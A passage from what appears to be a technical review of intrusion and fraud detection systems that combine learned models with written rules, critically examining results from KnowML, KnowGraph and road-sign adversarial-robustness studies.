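On the held-out day, the combined detector matches the tree because the selection procedure had set the network's weight to zero. This was mostly luck, since the procedure used only data from the training day, which could not show that the network would fail. One file from the held-out day had its records in random order, so the network's groups of 16 mixed benign records with attacks. Alemayehu and colleagues think this explains most of the false alerts, so the new attacks may not have caused the failure.

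The new attack types were also variants of the old ones. They were reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends requests in the victim's name to many servers, and the servers' replies flood the victim. The training day had reflection attacks too, through different services. The tree's 3.13% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack that works in some other way.

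The SlowITe attack comes closer to that. It ties up a server by holding connections open instead of flooding it. On an emulated industrial network, a version of the detector trained on CIC-DDoS2019 caught 98.3% to 99.5% of five kinds of flood and 94.4% of SlowITe, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.2%. These figures are preliminary, because that version predates the paper's stricter tests and the paper doesn't report how many flows of each attack the test included.

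The readable rules did help Alemayehu and colleagues spot a shortcut in their own tree, and they warned readers about it. On a second dataset, CICIoT23, the tree's main attack rules relied on a measurement labelled as the time between packets. The values were far too large for packets in a flood and seemed to reflect when the traffic was captured. Such a shortcut, like the window size that identified Hulk, is much harder to spot in a neural network or a forest of hundreds of trees.

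On CIC-DDoS2019, a tree with no depth limit was slightly more accurate than the combined detector, but harder to read. False alerts are a bigger practical problem. At 340 flows a second, the combined detector would raise about 7,400 false alerts an hour at the setting used in the table. The researchers recommend a stricter setting, which would raise 313 an hour and miss 0.11% of familiar attacks.

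### When an attack has to break a rule

Written rules are most useful when an attacker can't reach the goal without breaking one, because they can then catch the attack even if no one has seen it before. For example, a SYN flood needs many unfinished handshakes, and a sweep of unknown addresses will hit some that don't exist.

Many attacks don't have to break a rule. Someone who logs in with a stolen password completes every handshake correctly. An intruder at the water tank could lower the reading by a tenth of a millimetre a second. The discrepancy over ten seconds would be 1 millimetre, which is within the tolerance, but after an hour the reading would be wrong by 360 millimetres.

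The defender can also check the balance over the whole hour, but small errors add up over that time too. An inflow meter that reads 1% too high produces a discrepancy of 54 millimetres by itself, so the tolerance has to be wider. An intruder could then hide by going ten times slower still. As with the flood, the rule can slow the attack so much that an operator may notice the water first, but it doesn't stop the attack outright.

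An intruder who controls several sensors can falsify them consistently, for example by replaying old readings, which obey the laws of physics because they were once genuine. When Nijsse and colleagues spliced together pieces of real recordings, at most 0.36% of the records broke a rule, all of them at the joins. They also programmed an attacker who knew every rule and adjusted false readings to stay just inside the tolerances, in order to corrupt a shared detector's training data rather than hide a live attack. Checking the data against nine rules still prevented an estimated 78% of the damage (uncertainty range 57% to 97%). Having to obey the rules limited the harm the attacker could do, as it does in the mimicry attacks described earlier.

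A specification can also be wrong, as the printed valve rule was, or a programmer can implement it wrongly, as happened with the FIN packets in CIC-IDS2017.

Even a correct specification can cause false alarms when legitimate software departs from it. Sekar and colleagues note that different TCP programs interpret the standard in slightly different ways, so a strict state machine would reject some harmless traffic. They therefore wrote looser machines that accept everything the standard permits and somewhat more. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker can exploit the extra behavior the machines accept.

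### The cost of writing and maintaining specifications

Much of the work of specifying network protocols is already done, because standards documents define each protocol precisely. Sekar and colleagues could often work from textbooks instead. Their specification of the simple gateway machine takes less than a page. They argue that specifying a handful of protocols is enough to detect most attacks, although they tested this only on scans and denial of service.

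Even so, a specification can depend on where the detector sits. Packets pass through a gateway on their way between two computers, so the researchers had to add states that the TCP standard doesn't mention. They wrote the state machine for traffic outside the gateway and did not test it on attacks that appeared only in recordings from inside.

Industrial rules take more work because each plant needs its own. In *ARTINALI*, Aliabadi, Kamath and colleagues (2017) also call deriving such rules tedious and error-prone, and like Feng and colleagues they turned to automatic methods. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection for such systems, stresses that somebody must still verify the rules and lists rules for systems that change over time as a problem for future research.

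The TCP standard changes slowly, and one specification can serve thousands of networks. A rule based on the usual flow of a particular pump is useful at only one plant, and only until somebody replaces the pump. The rule will then raise false alerts until an engineer measures the new flow. If the operators switch it off in the meantime, it no longer protects that part of the plant.

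## KnowML: using knowledge of attack tools to choose what a detector measures

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *KnowML*, began with the programs that attackers use rather than a specification of how a system should behave. They collected thousands of public attack tools, worked out which properties of network traffic these tools let an attacker change, and built a detector that measures those properties. The detector then learned what was normal from benign traffic alone. Written knowledge therefore determines only what the detector measures, while the training data determine which measurements count as unusual.

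### Attacks that leave no trace in the inputs

Every TCP packet carries a window size. The denial-of-service attack Nkiller2 sets it to zero, which makes the server stop sending and wait. The attacker's packets can otherwise have normal sizes and timing, so a detector that records only packet sizes and timing cannot tell this attack from a normal connection.

We can state this exactly. As before, φ turns a connection z into a record φ(z), and the detector raises an alert if the score s(φ(z)) reaches a threshold t. If an attack produces the same mix of records as benign traffic, then for every s and every t

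share of attacks with s(φ(z)) ≥ t = share of benign connections with s(φ(z)) ≥ t

The detection rate equals the false-positive rate, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch 0.1% of these attacks. A better model would not help, because it changes only s. A later draft of the paper, *KNOWML*, makes the same point about automatic methods for improving a detector's inputs, which can reweight or recombine existing measurements but can't add one that nobody recorded. Recording the window size changes φ, so it can separate attacks from benign traffic they previously overlapped with.

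Attack traffic often overlaps only partly with benign traffic, and a threshold that allows many false positives can hide the overlap. Guo and colleagues trained a Gaussian mixture model, which learns how densely benign traffic is distributed and flags traffic in sparse regions. Using existing measurements, it caught 93% of the traffic from GoldenEye, a tool that floods web servers, but also flagged 11% of benign traffic. When the threshold was set to flag only 0.1% of benign traffic, it caught 18% of the GoldenEye traffic.

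The paper sorts the attacks that existing detectors miss into three types. Some, like Nkiller2, show up only in a property that the detector doesn't measure. Others are spread over many machines. If 1,000 machines each open two connections to a server, each machine's traffic looks harmless, and only a count kept for the server shows all 2,000 connections. The remaining attacks have no unusual volume. For example, a program can try many passwords through a single SSH connection, so a detector that counts connections will count only one.

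The 2002 detector that Sekar and colleagues built on protocol rules already counted by server, but many feature sets still describe each flow separately. One example is the feature set from CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flow records in CIC-IDS2017. Using those features, a Gaussian mixture model scored an F1 of 0.75 on a TCP flood from one machine and 0 on a TCP flood from many machines.

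### From a tool's option to a measurement

Guo and colleagues covered three attack families: TCP denial of service, HTTP denial of service, and SSH password guessing. They searched GitHub for the names of these attacks and common variations on them, and found 7,853 repositories.

An attack tool's instructions usually list its options, and each option corresponds to something an attacker might want to change. GPT-4o mini, a language model, extracted these options from the tools' repositories in 26 hours. A person spending ten minutes on each repository would need more than 160 working days.

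Guo and colleagues checked the results against human analysis of 150 repositories. The model found 91% of the options that people had found, but 54% of its answers matched nothing on the human list. They attribute most of these mismatches to wording, such as "Randomize Ports" in one list and "Random Port Targeting" in the other. The unmatched answers would also include any options the model invented.

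Suppose one tool has an option for setting the TCP window size. The language model extracts it, and another program groups it with similarly worded options from other tools. The option then becomes a node in a knowledge graph, linked to the tool, the group and the attack family. The graph has 5,410 nodes and 27,876 links.

Three inference rules turn the graph into a list of things to measure. The first gives each option its own measurement, so the window size goes on the list. For each pair of communicating machines, the software keeps running statistics on the window sizes, including their mean and standard deviation. An ordinary client might announce windows of about 64,000 bytes, so the mean stays near that figure. During an Nkiller2 attack, the mean is zero, which a detector trained on benign traffic should score as unusual.

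The graph contains the option but not the values that attackers give it. The *KNOWML* draft explains that the researchers left the values out on purpose, so that the measurements would also suit settings they had not seen. It also shows that three settings of Fiberfox, a web-flooding tool, produce quite different packet counts and connection lengths, so a rule written for one setting could easily miss the others.

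The second inference rule covers options that attackers can combine. For example, some TCP flooding tools can also split their packets into fragments, so the list includes a count of fragmented TCP packets. If option A is linked to B, and B to C, the rule also links A to C. The third rule picks out options that recur across attack families and adds measurements that combine the traffic from all sources to one destination, which are meant to reveal attacks spread over many machines.

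The result was 214 measurements, including details of HTTP requests and SSH logins. (The paper's breakdown by category adds up to 297, so some categories presumably overlap.)

Any success of this method is due partly to the graph and partly to the judgement of the people who used it. Guo and colleagues decided how to measure each option and which combinations made sense, and they acknowledge that other experts might choose differently. The later draft says the method "removes designer bias", but its diagram of the process includes a step for expert analysis.

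### Results on 28 attack variants

The researchers compared their measurements with three other feature sets: the CICFlowMeter set, a standard set based on Cisco's NetFlow format for monitoring networks, and the 100 hand-chosen measurements from Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector.

Each feature set was used to train three models on benign traffic only: the Gaussian mixture model, a denoising autoencoder, and Kitsune's own model. The denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct records from slightly corrupted copies. Kitsune's model uses many small autoencoders, each for a group of related measurements. The thresholds allowed a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%.

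Some of the 28 attack variants came from CIC-IDS2017 or from CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 connected devices. The researchers simulated others by altering benign traffic, and recorded the rest by running public attack tools against one of their own computers. The table gives the paper's average F1 for the eight variants without unusual volume.

| Feature set | Gaussian mixture | Denoising autoencoder | Kitsune's model |
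|---|---|---|---|
| NetFlow-based | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CICFlowMeter | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Kitsune | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| KnowML | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The other feature sets often failed completely on the low-volume attacks and the attacks with unmeasured properties, where 99 of their 144 scores were 0.0000.

KnowML's measurements scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on Nkiller2, and at least 0.96 on two attacks that send abnormal HTTP headers. CICFlowMeter reached 0.87 on Nkiller2 in one test, which makes sense because it records the window size at the start of a connection. Kitsune's measurements, which leave out the window size, scored 0 on Nkiller2 in five of six tests.

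The low-volume results may contain a copying error. CICFlowMeter's three scores on a slow TCP attack match its three Nkiller2 scores from CICIoT2023 to four decimal places. Correcting the error could not close the gap in the table, because it affects only one of the eight variants in each average.

KnowML had less of an advantage on high-volume attacks. With Kitsune's model, Kitsune's own measurements beat KnowML's on 7 of the 15 attacks used to test whether a detector can handle different numbers of sources. On GoldenEye, one of the other eight, Kitsune's measurements scored 0 and KnowML's scored 0.995.

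KnowML's worst results were on password guessing against SSH in CIC-IDS2017. It scored 0.96 with the Gaussian mixture model but only 0.45 with the denoising autoencoder and 0.22 with Kitsune's model. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the choice of model matters little. A detector needs both a measurement that reveals the attack and a model that uses it. With 214 measurements, a model may miss a few unusual values among many normal ones.

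### Tuning, unfamiliar computers and false alerts

The models did not train on attacks, but Guo and colleagues used attacks to choose the models' settings. They tried 94 combinations of settings on each feature set and picked the best using 14 of the 28 attack variants. This seems to have made little difference to KnowML. Its scores averaged between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the model, on the five low-volume variants left out of the search, and between 0.90 and 0.96 on the three included in it.

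The attacks that the researchers recorded themselves raise a more serious problem. The researchers ran these attacks from a MacBook against a Dell computer, but the detectors were trained on benign traffic from other networks. An anomaly detector could flag the recordings just because its training data contained no traffic from these two computers, and it could flag harmless traffic between them for the same reason.

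KnowML's measurements include the time-to-live value, which Bouke and colleagues found could separate attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly in UNSW-NB15. With Kitsune's model, KnowML scored above 0.999 on the password guessing that its researchers recorded, but 0.22 on password guessing in CIC-IDS2017, where the benign traffic and the attacks came from the same testbed.

These scores are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it. KnowML scored about 0.97 on password guessing in CICIoT2023, where the attacks and benign traffic also share a testbed. The initial window size that CICFlowMeter records could also reveal an unfamiliar computer, yet detection using CICFlowMeter's measurements scored 0 on the recorded password guessing. Testing on benign traffic between the same MacBook and Dell would show whether the detector flags the attack or the computers.

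Even the strict false-positive limit might produce too many alerts. KnowML updates its measurements with every packet, and Guo and colleagues' June 2026 revision describes 10,000 packets a second as typical. If the detector scored each packet, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean ten false alerts a second, or 864,000 a day. The revision reports a false-positive rate of at most 0.0137%, which would mean up to about 118,000 a day. Grouping alerts from the same connection would reduce the number of alerts.

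Encryption limits the method as well. The *KNOWML* draft excludes attacks that a detector could find only by inspecting packet contents, because encryption now makes such inspection impractical. However, ordinary web encryption also hides HTTP headers, so the detector can measure them only where it can access decrypted traffic.

### The 2026 revision and a second team's test

The revision no longer treats low-volume attacks as a separate type. It also adds a comparison with incremental learning, which keeps updating the model, and contrastive learning, which trains the model to place benign and malicious traffic far apart. Both techniques are meant to help learned detectors handle change, but Guo and colleagues report that neither made up for missing measurements, as expected from the argument about φ.

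*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that combines a neural network with logical rules. One of the systems it is compared with is KnowML, which the paper cites as a 2026 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy paper. Saad, Bardhi and colleagues implemented KnowML themselves, using Kitsune's model. On CIC-IDS2017, their implementation had an F1 of 0.883 and a false-positive rate of 13.2% at the smallest training size. With a hundred times as much training data, its F1 fell to 0.792 and its false-positive rate rose to 26.0%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, these rates would produce 132,000 and 260,000 false alerts a day.

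These figures are so far from the original ones that the two teams were probably not measuring the same thing. Guo and colleagues set the threshold to keep false positives at or below 0.1%, a limit that Saad and colleagues clearly did not apply to KnowML. Guo and colleagues also trained on 80% of the benign traffic, while Saad and colleagues matched the number of benign flows to the number of attack examples. With 50 examples from each of five attack families, KnowML would have had only about 250 benign flows to learn from.

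The two teams may also have built different software. Guo and colleagues had a similar experience with Whisper, a rival detector that caught almost nothing when they tried it, and they left it out of their comparison. A reimplementation can perform poorly because the method is weak or because someone made a mistake in rebuilding it.

The rise in false alerts is especially odd because more benign training data should normally reduce them. Saad and colleagues say KnowML failed to improve because it is weak on quiet attacks. That weakness could explain missed attacks, but not a doubling of the false-positive rate, which may instead come from the threshold or the implementation.

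KnowML was also tested without a fixed threshold, which avoids part of this problem. Its AUROC was 0.962 across all attacks, and the detector separated denial of service, web attacks and password guessing from benign traffic. But the AUROC was 0.594 for botnet traffic and only 0.210 for port scans, which the detector usually rated as more normal than benign traffic.

Speed could be another obstacle. In this implementation, KnowML took about 47 milliseconds per flow, compared with 13 for Kitsune. At a million flows a day, KnowML would need about 13 hours of computing and Kitsune less than 4. The revision describes KnowML's measurements as practical to compute, which may well be true, because running the model took nearly all of the 47 milliseconds.

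### New to the model but known to the graph

The models in the original experiment trained on no attacks, so none of the 28 variants were in their training data. However, the knowledge graph probably already covered most of them. Guo and colleagues took the simulated attacks from the graph. They recorded the others with Fiberfox and Patator, a password-guessing program, and they cite both tools as examples of what their analysis of the graph revealed. All 28 variants also belong to the three attack families they used to build the graph.

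The table compares some of these attacks with the ones from the second team's test.

| Attacks | Covered by the graph? | Result with KnowML's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated attacks | Yes | F1 of 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Seven recordings of Fiberfox and Patator | Very probably | F1 of 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Web attacks, second test | Only related HTTP tools | Separated from benign traffic |
| Botnet, second test | No | AUROC of 0.59 |
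| Port scans, second test | No | AUROC of 0.21 |

The first two rows support the claim that measuring a property can help a detector catch an attack its model has never seen, if somebody has recorded that attackers change that property. The last two rows suggest that this help may not extend to attack families outside the graph, but those results come from the implementation with the unexplained false alerts. The web attacks are a partial exception, perhaps because the HTTP measurements designed for floods also reveal other misuse of a web server.

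This limit matters less if new attacks often reuse old methods, and the *KNOWML* draft argues that they do. Researchers reported the zero-window trick in 2008, 2009 and 2024, and a denial-of-service attack from 2025 combined a header exploit from 2024 with a technique from 2020. A graph of older tools could have helped choose the right measurements for detecting attacks like these. It would be less useful against a method that nobody has published, or one that a tool uses without listing it as an option.

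A stronger test would keep some attacks out of the graph as well as the training data. The researchers could build the graph without any SSH tools and test the detector on password guessing. They could also build it only from tools published before a certain date and test on attacks that appeared later, which would be closer to what a defender faces. In both cases, the people who turn options into measurements must not know the test attacks.

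Guo and colleagues did not test evasion either. They expect KnowML to make evasion harder because it measures the properties that attackers control. But attackers can easily change any option in their tools, so measuring an option gives lasting protection only if the attack fails when that option is set to a normal value. This seems to be true of the window size in Nkiller2, since a server that receives a normal window size can go on sending. Measuring random padding doesn't give lasting protection, because an attacker can leave the padding out and still flood the server.

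## KnowGraph: logical rules that correct a neural network's output

KnowML uses written knowledge to choose what a detector measures, while *KnowGraph* (Zhou, Lal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the outputs of trained neural networks. Several networks each predict a different property of the same event, and logical rules state how those properties are related. When the predictions conflict, the system adjusts its verdict.

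### Three models and three rules

One of the system's two tasks is to detect lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one computer logs in to others, often with stolen passwords. Zhou and colleagues treat the network as a graph in which each computer is a node and each login from one computer to another is an edge. A graph neural network describes each node with a list of numbers and repeatedly combines that list with those of the node's neighbours, so the description also reflects the surrounding computers.

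The main model estimates whether a login is malicious, and it is trained without examples of attacks. It learns to give low scores to real logins and high scores to randomly chosen pairs of computers that never connected. It therefore learns which computers normally connect and gives unlikely connections high scores, which mark them as suspicious.

A second model predicts whether the login uses NTLM, a Windows login protocol less secure than the alternative, Kerberos. A third estimates whether the login is malicious from everything within two steps of the computers involved.

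One rule links malicious logins to NTLM. The other two require the main model and the surroundings model to agree, one on malicious logins and the other on benign ones.

### Combining scores and rules

The system combines its scores and rules in a Markov logic network, which gives a probability to every possible combination of answers, called an assignment:

P(assignment) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the models and rules that the assignment satisfies)

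Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rule has a learned weight. A model that gives its statement a probability of z has the weight ln(z / (1 − z)), which is positive when z is above 0.5 and negative when z is below 0.5.

Suppose the main model gives 0.4 for "malicious", the second model gives 0.9 for "NTLM", and the rule "NTLM implies malicious" has a weight of 1.5. The models' weights are then −0.41 and 2.20. Only an NTLM login that is not malicious breaks the rule, because an "if A then B" rule holds whenever A is false.

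| Malicious? | NTLM? | Weights that apply | Sum | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −0.41 + 2.20 + 1.5 | 3.29 | 26.9 |
| Yes | No | −0.41 + 1.5 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| No | Yes | 2.20 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| No | No | 1.5 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The exponentials add up to 43.4, and the two malicious rows account for 29.9 of that, so the combined probability of "malicious" is about 0.69, up from the main model's 0.4. If an attacker makes the second model output 0.1 for "NTLM", the combined probability is about 0.42, which removes the increase from the rule but is not below the main model's own estimate.

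This step can't ensure that predictions comply with rules that have finite weights, though Zhou and colleagues write that it does. In the example, the assignment that breaks the rule still has a probability of 21%.

A rule's weight also limits how much the rule can correct the main model. A weight of 1.5 can multiply the odds of an attack by at most e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the main model gives an attack a probability of 0.01, the rule can raise it to at most 0.043. Raising it to 0.5 would take a weight of about 4.6, but then every login that is certain to be NTLM and has a probability of 0.01 from the main model would also score at least 0.5. Such a rule helps most when the main model is uncertain. It does little about unknown unknowns, where the model is confidently wrong, unless the defender accepts many more false alerts.

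The number of assignments doubles with every added statement, so Zhou and colleagues approximate the full calculation with another graph network, which they train partly on labeled examples.

### Which way the rule points

In words, the rule is that malicious logins use NTLM. Zhou and colleagues first write it in logic as "NTLM implies malicious", as in the example above, but they write it as "malicious implies NTLM" when they list the rules for their experiment. These statements are converses, so one can be true while the other is false.

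The table shows how the direction changes the result when the main model gives 0.4 and the rule's weight is 1.5.

| Second model's probability of NTLM | "NTLM implies malicious" | "Malicious implies NTLM" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

With a positive weight, the first version can only raise the probability that a login is malicious, which can cause false alerts on harmless NTLM logins. The second can only lower that probability, and it does so for logins that don't use NTLM, so it can hide an attack that uses Kerberos. The second version is more dangerous when attacks are novel, and it is the one in the experiment's list of rules.

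### The Los Alamos test

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 58 days of records from the internal network of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They describe the data as 1.6 billion authentication events, but the laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* gives that number as the total for five kinds of record, including website lookups and network flows. Removing repeated logins left 45 million edges, of which 518 were malicious. These came from a red team, a group that attacks a network to test it. FKIE-CAD, a German research group, warns in its guide to the data, *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, that there may be other, unconfirmed signs of intrusion.

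The laboratory's login records include the authentication type, although some values are missing. A program could therefore look up the type for most logins, and an attacker could not change the result by fooling the second model. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why they have that model predict the type instead.

The training data end before the first malicious login, so all the attacks were new to the neural networks, but the people who wrote the rules may already have seen them. Zhou and colleagues say they verified the rules in the dataset, whose only labeled attacks come after the training period. To check that malicious logins use NTLM, they would have had to look at the attacks in the test.

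KnowGraph reports results separately for a graph seen in training and for a new one. It doesn't explain how the seen graph could contain attacks if training stopped before the first attack. Performance fell as the days passed, so the "seen" results may come from soon after training ended.

| Detector | Seen graph: AUROC | New graph: AUROC | New graph: attacks caught at 0.5% false positives | New graph: attacks caught at 2% false positives |
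|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.995 | 0.897 | 0% | 25.3% |
| Surroundings model | 0.9995 | 0.827 | 16.5% | 39.5% |
| KnowGraph | 0.9999 | 0.911 | 35.5% | 59.1% |

On the seen graph, the surroundings model and KnowGraph both caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But KnowGraph ranked the attacks better, with an average precision of 0.89 compared with 0.32 for the surroundings model. Average precision is the share of alerts that are real, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more attacks.

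On the new graph, KnowGraph caught more than twice as many attacks as either detector at the stricter setting, but its average precision fell to 0.085. The full dataset has about 87,000 edges for each malicious one. At that ratio, a detector that catches 35.5% of attacks and flags 0.5% of benign logins raises about 1,200 false alerts for each attack it catches. A few of those alerts might be unlabeled intrusions.

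### Rules or just more models?

Ensembling, or combining the scores of several models, often improves detection because the models' errors partly cancel out. Two of the three rules require only that two detectors agree, so they are effectively ensembling written in logic. Only the NTLM rule encodes knowledge about how attackers behave.

Zhou and colleagues also tested some combinations of models on the new graph. The main model alone had an AUROC of 0.897. Adding the NTLM model and its rule raised this to 0.900, adding the surroundings model instead raised it to 0.901, and adding both raised it to 0.911. The NTLM model and its rule therefore added 0.003 to the main model alone, and 0.010 when the surroundings model was already included.

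These tests report only AUROC, so they don't show how much the NTLM rule contributed to the large improvement at low false-positive rates. They also don't separate the rule's effect from that of the extra model that comes with it. The paper claims the rules work better than simple methods such as averaging the scores, but the comparison doesn't include averaging. A fairer test would give the same three scores to a combiner with no rules.

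### Fraud on eBay

The other task was to find buyers and sellers on eBay who collude, for example to manipulate prices or exchange fake feedback. The data covered 40 days in early 2022, with about four million transactions and 1,330 new cases of collusion a day. The researchers trained on the first 20 days and used the last 20 as the new graph.

To detect collusion on eBay, KnowGraph combined eight models. The main one was the core of eBay's existing system, and others detected particular kinds of collusion, such as fraud with a stolen account. Most of the rules had little to do with how fraud works. Some stated that each particular kind of collusion counts as collusion, and others that two general models should agree. But two rules came from eBay's experts. One marked a transaction as suspicious if there was little feedback and the buyer's or seller's account was new. The other did so if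 there was a gap between the price and the total value and the billing and delivery postcodes were different.

| Detector | Seen graph: AUROC | Seen graph: cases caught at 0.5% false positives | New graph: AUROC | New graph: cases caught at 0.5% false positives | New graph: cases caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.892 | 71.7% | 0.498 | 0% | 1.0% |
| KnowGraph | 0.978 | 71.4% | 0.609 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
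| KnowGraph with weight noise | 0.968 | 73.1% | 0.649 | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Random guessing would catch 0.5% of cases at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 2% at a rate of 2%. On the new graph, the models and rules alone did no better at these rates, despite their higher AUROC. The improvement came from weight noise, another form of ensembling, which makes small random changes to the networks and averages the results.

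Even that improvement may rest on very few cases. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set containing 209 cases of collusion, in which weight noise would have raised the number caught from one to six. At eBay's daily volumes, the rates with weight noise would catch about 38 of the 1,330 cases and produce 20,000 false alerts.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that average precision on the new graph rose from 0.0001 to 0.167. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rates, which allow an ordinary average precision of no more than about 0.04 if one transaction in about 3,300 is collusive. Collusion may have been much more common in the test sample, or the paper may have used an unusual version of average precision.

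The learned rule weights are another reason to doubt how much the rules contributed. The largest in magnitude was −0.015, and a negative weight makes an assignment that satisfies the rule slightly less likely. In the formula, all the published weights together could change the odds by at most about 7%, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 52%. Changes this small matter only between transactions with nearly equal scores. Much of the gain may therefore come from the network that approximates the calculation, which also learns from labels.

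The best evidence for written knowledge comes from the experts' two rules used alone, which were weak but kept working in the new period. Between the seen and new graphs, the main model's average precision fell from 0.587 to almost zero, while the account rule's rose from 0.043 to 0.053 and the price and postcode rule's rose from 0.038 to 0.069.

Yet the system gave these two rules weights below 0.002. One likely reason is that it learned the weights on data where the main model was accurate, so the rules had little to add. A weight learned from familiar data can be too low for a rule that becomes useful when the data change.

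### When extra models and rules help

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) had already met this problem with road signs in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their main network recognised signs almost perfectly in normal pictures, so training the system on those pictures alone would have given that network nearly all the weight. They therefore randomly flipped its output in some training examples, which forced the system to give weight to the other models.

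Those auxiliary models recognise features such as a sign's shape or its digits. The researchers distinguish permissive rules from preventative ones. In a permissive rule, the feature is enough to identify the sign, as in "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". In a preventative rule, the sign must have the feature, as in "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". Likewise, "NTLM implies malicious" is permissive, and "malicious implies NTLM" is preventative.

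An auxiliary model helps if its truth rate, α, is higher than its false rate, ε. For the permissive octagon model, α is the share of stop signs on which it reports an octagon, and ε is the share of other signs on which it does so. For the preventative model, α is the share of other signs on which it reports no octagon, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it reports no octagon.

In the simplest case, the main model is always right on normal pictures and always wrong on attacked ones. Suppose there are n permissive and n preventative models, all with the same α and ε, and the two possible answers are equally common. If the models err independently, then

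accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²)

The paper has 2n instead of n in the exponent, but its proof includes only n of the 2n independent votes. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, ten models of each kind guarantee about 92% accuracy, and twenty of each guarantee about 99%.

A more general theorem gives a condition under which the combined system must beat the main model:

γ > √(4/(n + 1) × ln(1/(1 − a)))

Here a is the main model's accuracy averaged over normal and attacked inputs. γ is the main model's accuracy minus one half, plus the truth rates of one kind of auxiliary model, minus the false rates of the other kind, all divided by n + 1. The condition must hold for both normal and attacked inputs, and for whichever answer gives the lower γ. The threshold falls as n grows, so a large number of mediocre models can be enough.

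The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the road-sign experiment, each sign had one permissive and one preventative rule. With n = 1, γ can't exceed 0.75, but the threshold is at least 1.18 for any main model that is right half the time, so the theorem doesn't explain why the experiment worked.

The full system worked well on the attacks tested. With stickers on digital pictures of 40 stop signs, the main model recognised 2 signs and the full system recognised 35. Both recognised all 40 without stickers. Against faint noise spread over the whole picture, the full system raised accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8%, but it lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 99.4% to 98.3%. The published tables show results from the training setting that worked best for each type of attack, and a defender could not know that setting in advance. However, the full system also outperformed the main model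 across 46 attacks and distortions with a single fixed setting.

The experiment used only 12 of the dataset's 43 sign types, because covering all 43 would have required many more rules and models. Gürel and colleagues also expect every new application to need its own rules from experts.

### One manipulation that fools every model

The guarantees depend on the models' errors being independent, given the correct answer and whether the input is an attack. If an attacker's change fools each of three models 20% of the time and their errors are independent, it fools all three only 0.8% of the time. But it fools all three 20% of the time if they share the same weakness, leaving no conflict for the rules to correct.

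In the road-sign system, a separate program first extracts the sign's border, and the shape models use only that border as input. Stickers or noise that change the main model's output often leave the border intact, so the shape models can provide a check on that output.

But the strongest attacks in the experiment targeted only the main model. An attacker who designed changes for both the main model and the border extraction might do better. Some parts of the system can't be attacked with the usual search, which uses a model's internal workings, so Gürel and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the whole system and attacked the imitation. A mistake in the imitation could make the real system look safer than it is.

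*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) points out that noise designed to defeat one classifier may also affect others that recognise unrelated things. The paper studies attacks that fool several chosen classifiers while leaving the rest mostly accurate. An attacker with that much control could fool the models that the rules depend on to expose the attack.

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) uses rules about which labels belong together, both to train classifiers and to detect manipulated inputs. These classifiers can give an input several labels at once. If a manipulated picture gets the label "cat" but not "animal", the labels contradict the rule that every cat is an animal, so the system can reject the picture without knowing how it was altered.

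The method uses no examples of attacks in training, but it works best when the attacker doesn't know the rules. Melacci and colleagues also designed an attack that takes the rules into account. In the example, the attacker would look for a change that produces both "cat" and "animal", so that there is no contradiction to detect.

KnowGraph's models may be more likely to fail together than the road-sign models, because all three Los Alamos models learn from the same graph of logins. If an intruder first made several harmless-looking logins between two computers, both the main model and the surroundings model might classify a later malicious login as normal. Zhou and colleagues tested KnowGraph on later data but not against attackers who adapt to it.

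### When a rule stops being true

A rule can also fail when every model works correctly. Suppose intruders switch from NTLM to Kerberos. The second model correctly gives "NTLM" a probability of 0.1, so the rule "malicious implies NTLM" lowers the main model's probability of "malicious" from 0.4 to 0.17, and the system becomes less likely to detect the attack.

The other direction, "NTLM implies malicious", can fail because of an ordinary change on the network. If a company installs harmless software that uses NTLM, the main model might give its logins a score of 0.1. If the second model's score is 0.9, the rule raises the main model's score to 0.27. With a threshold between 0.1 and 0.27, each of these logins causes a false alert.

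In both cases, a modest weight reduces the damage by limiting how far the rule can move the score. An engineer can also read the rule, see that it is out of date and remove it. Zhou and colleagues note that changing the rules requires retraining only the part of the system that combines the scores. But somebody first has to notice that the rule has failed, and the system raises no alert when it misses an attack.

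### Checking anomalies against a knowledge graph

*Neurosymbolic learning and domain knowledge-driven explainable AI for enhanced IoT network attack* (Kalutharage, Liu and Chrysoulas, 2025) applies knowledge at a similar point in a detector for the Internet of Things. A learned model first flags unusual traffic and identifies the measurements that contributed most to the alert. A knowledge graph, built from data and expert knowledge, then helps decide whether the anomaly is a real attack. Its rules include thresholds for traffic measurements. If the system confirms an attack, it matches the attack to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and suggests a response.

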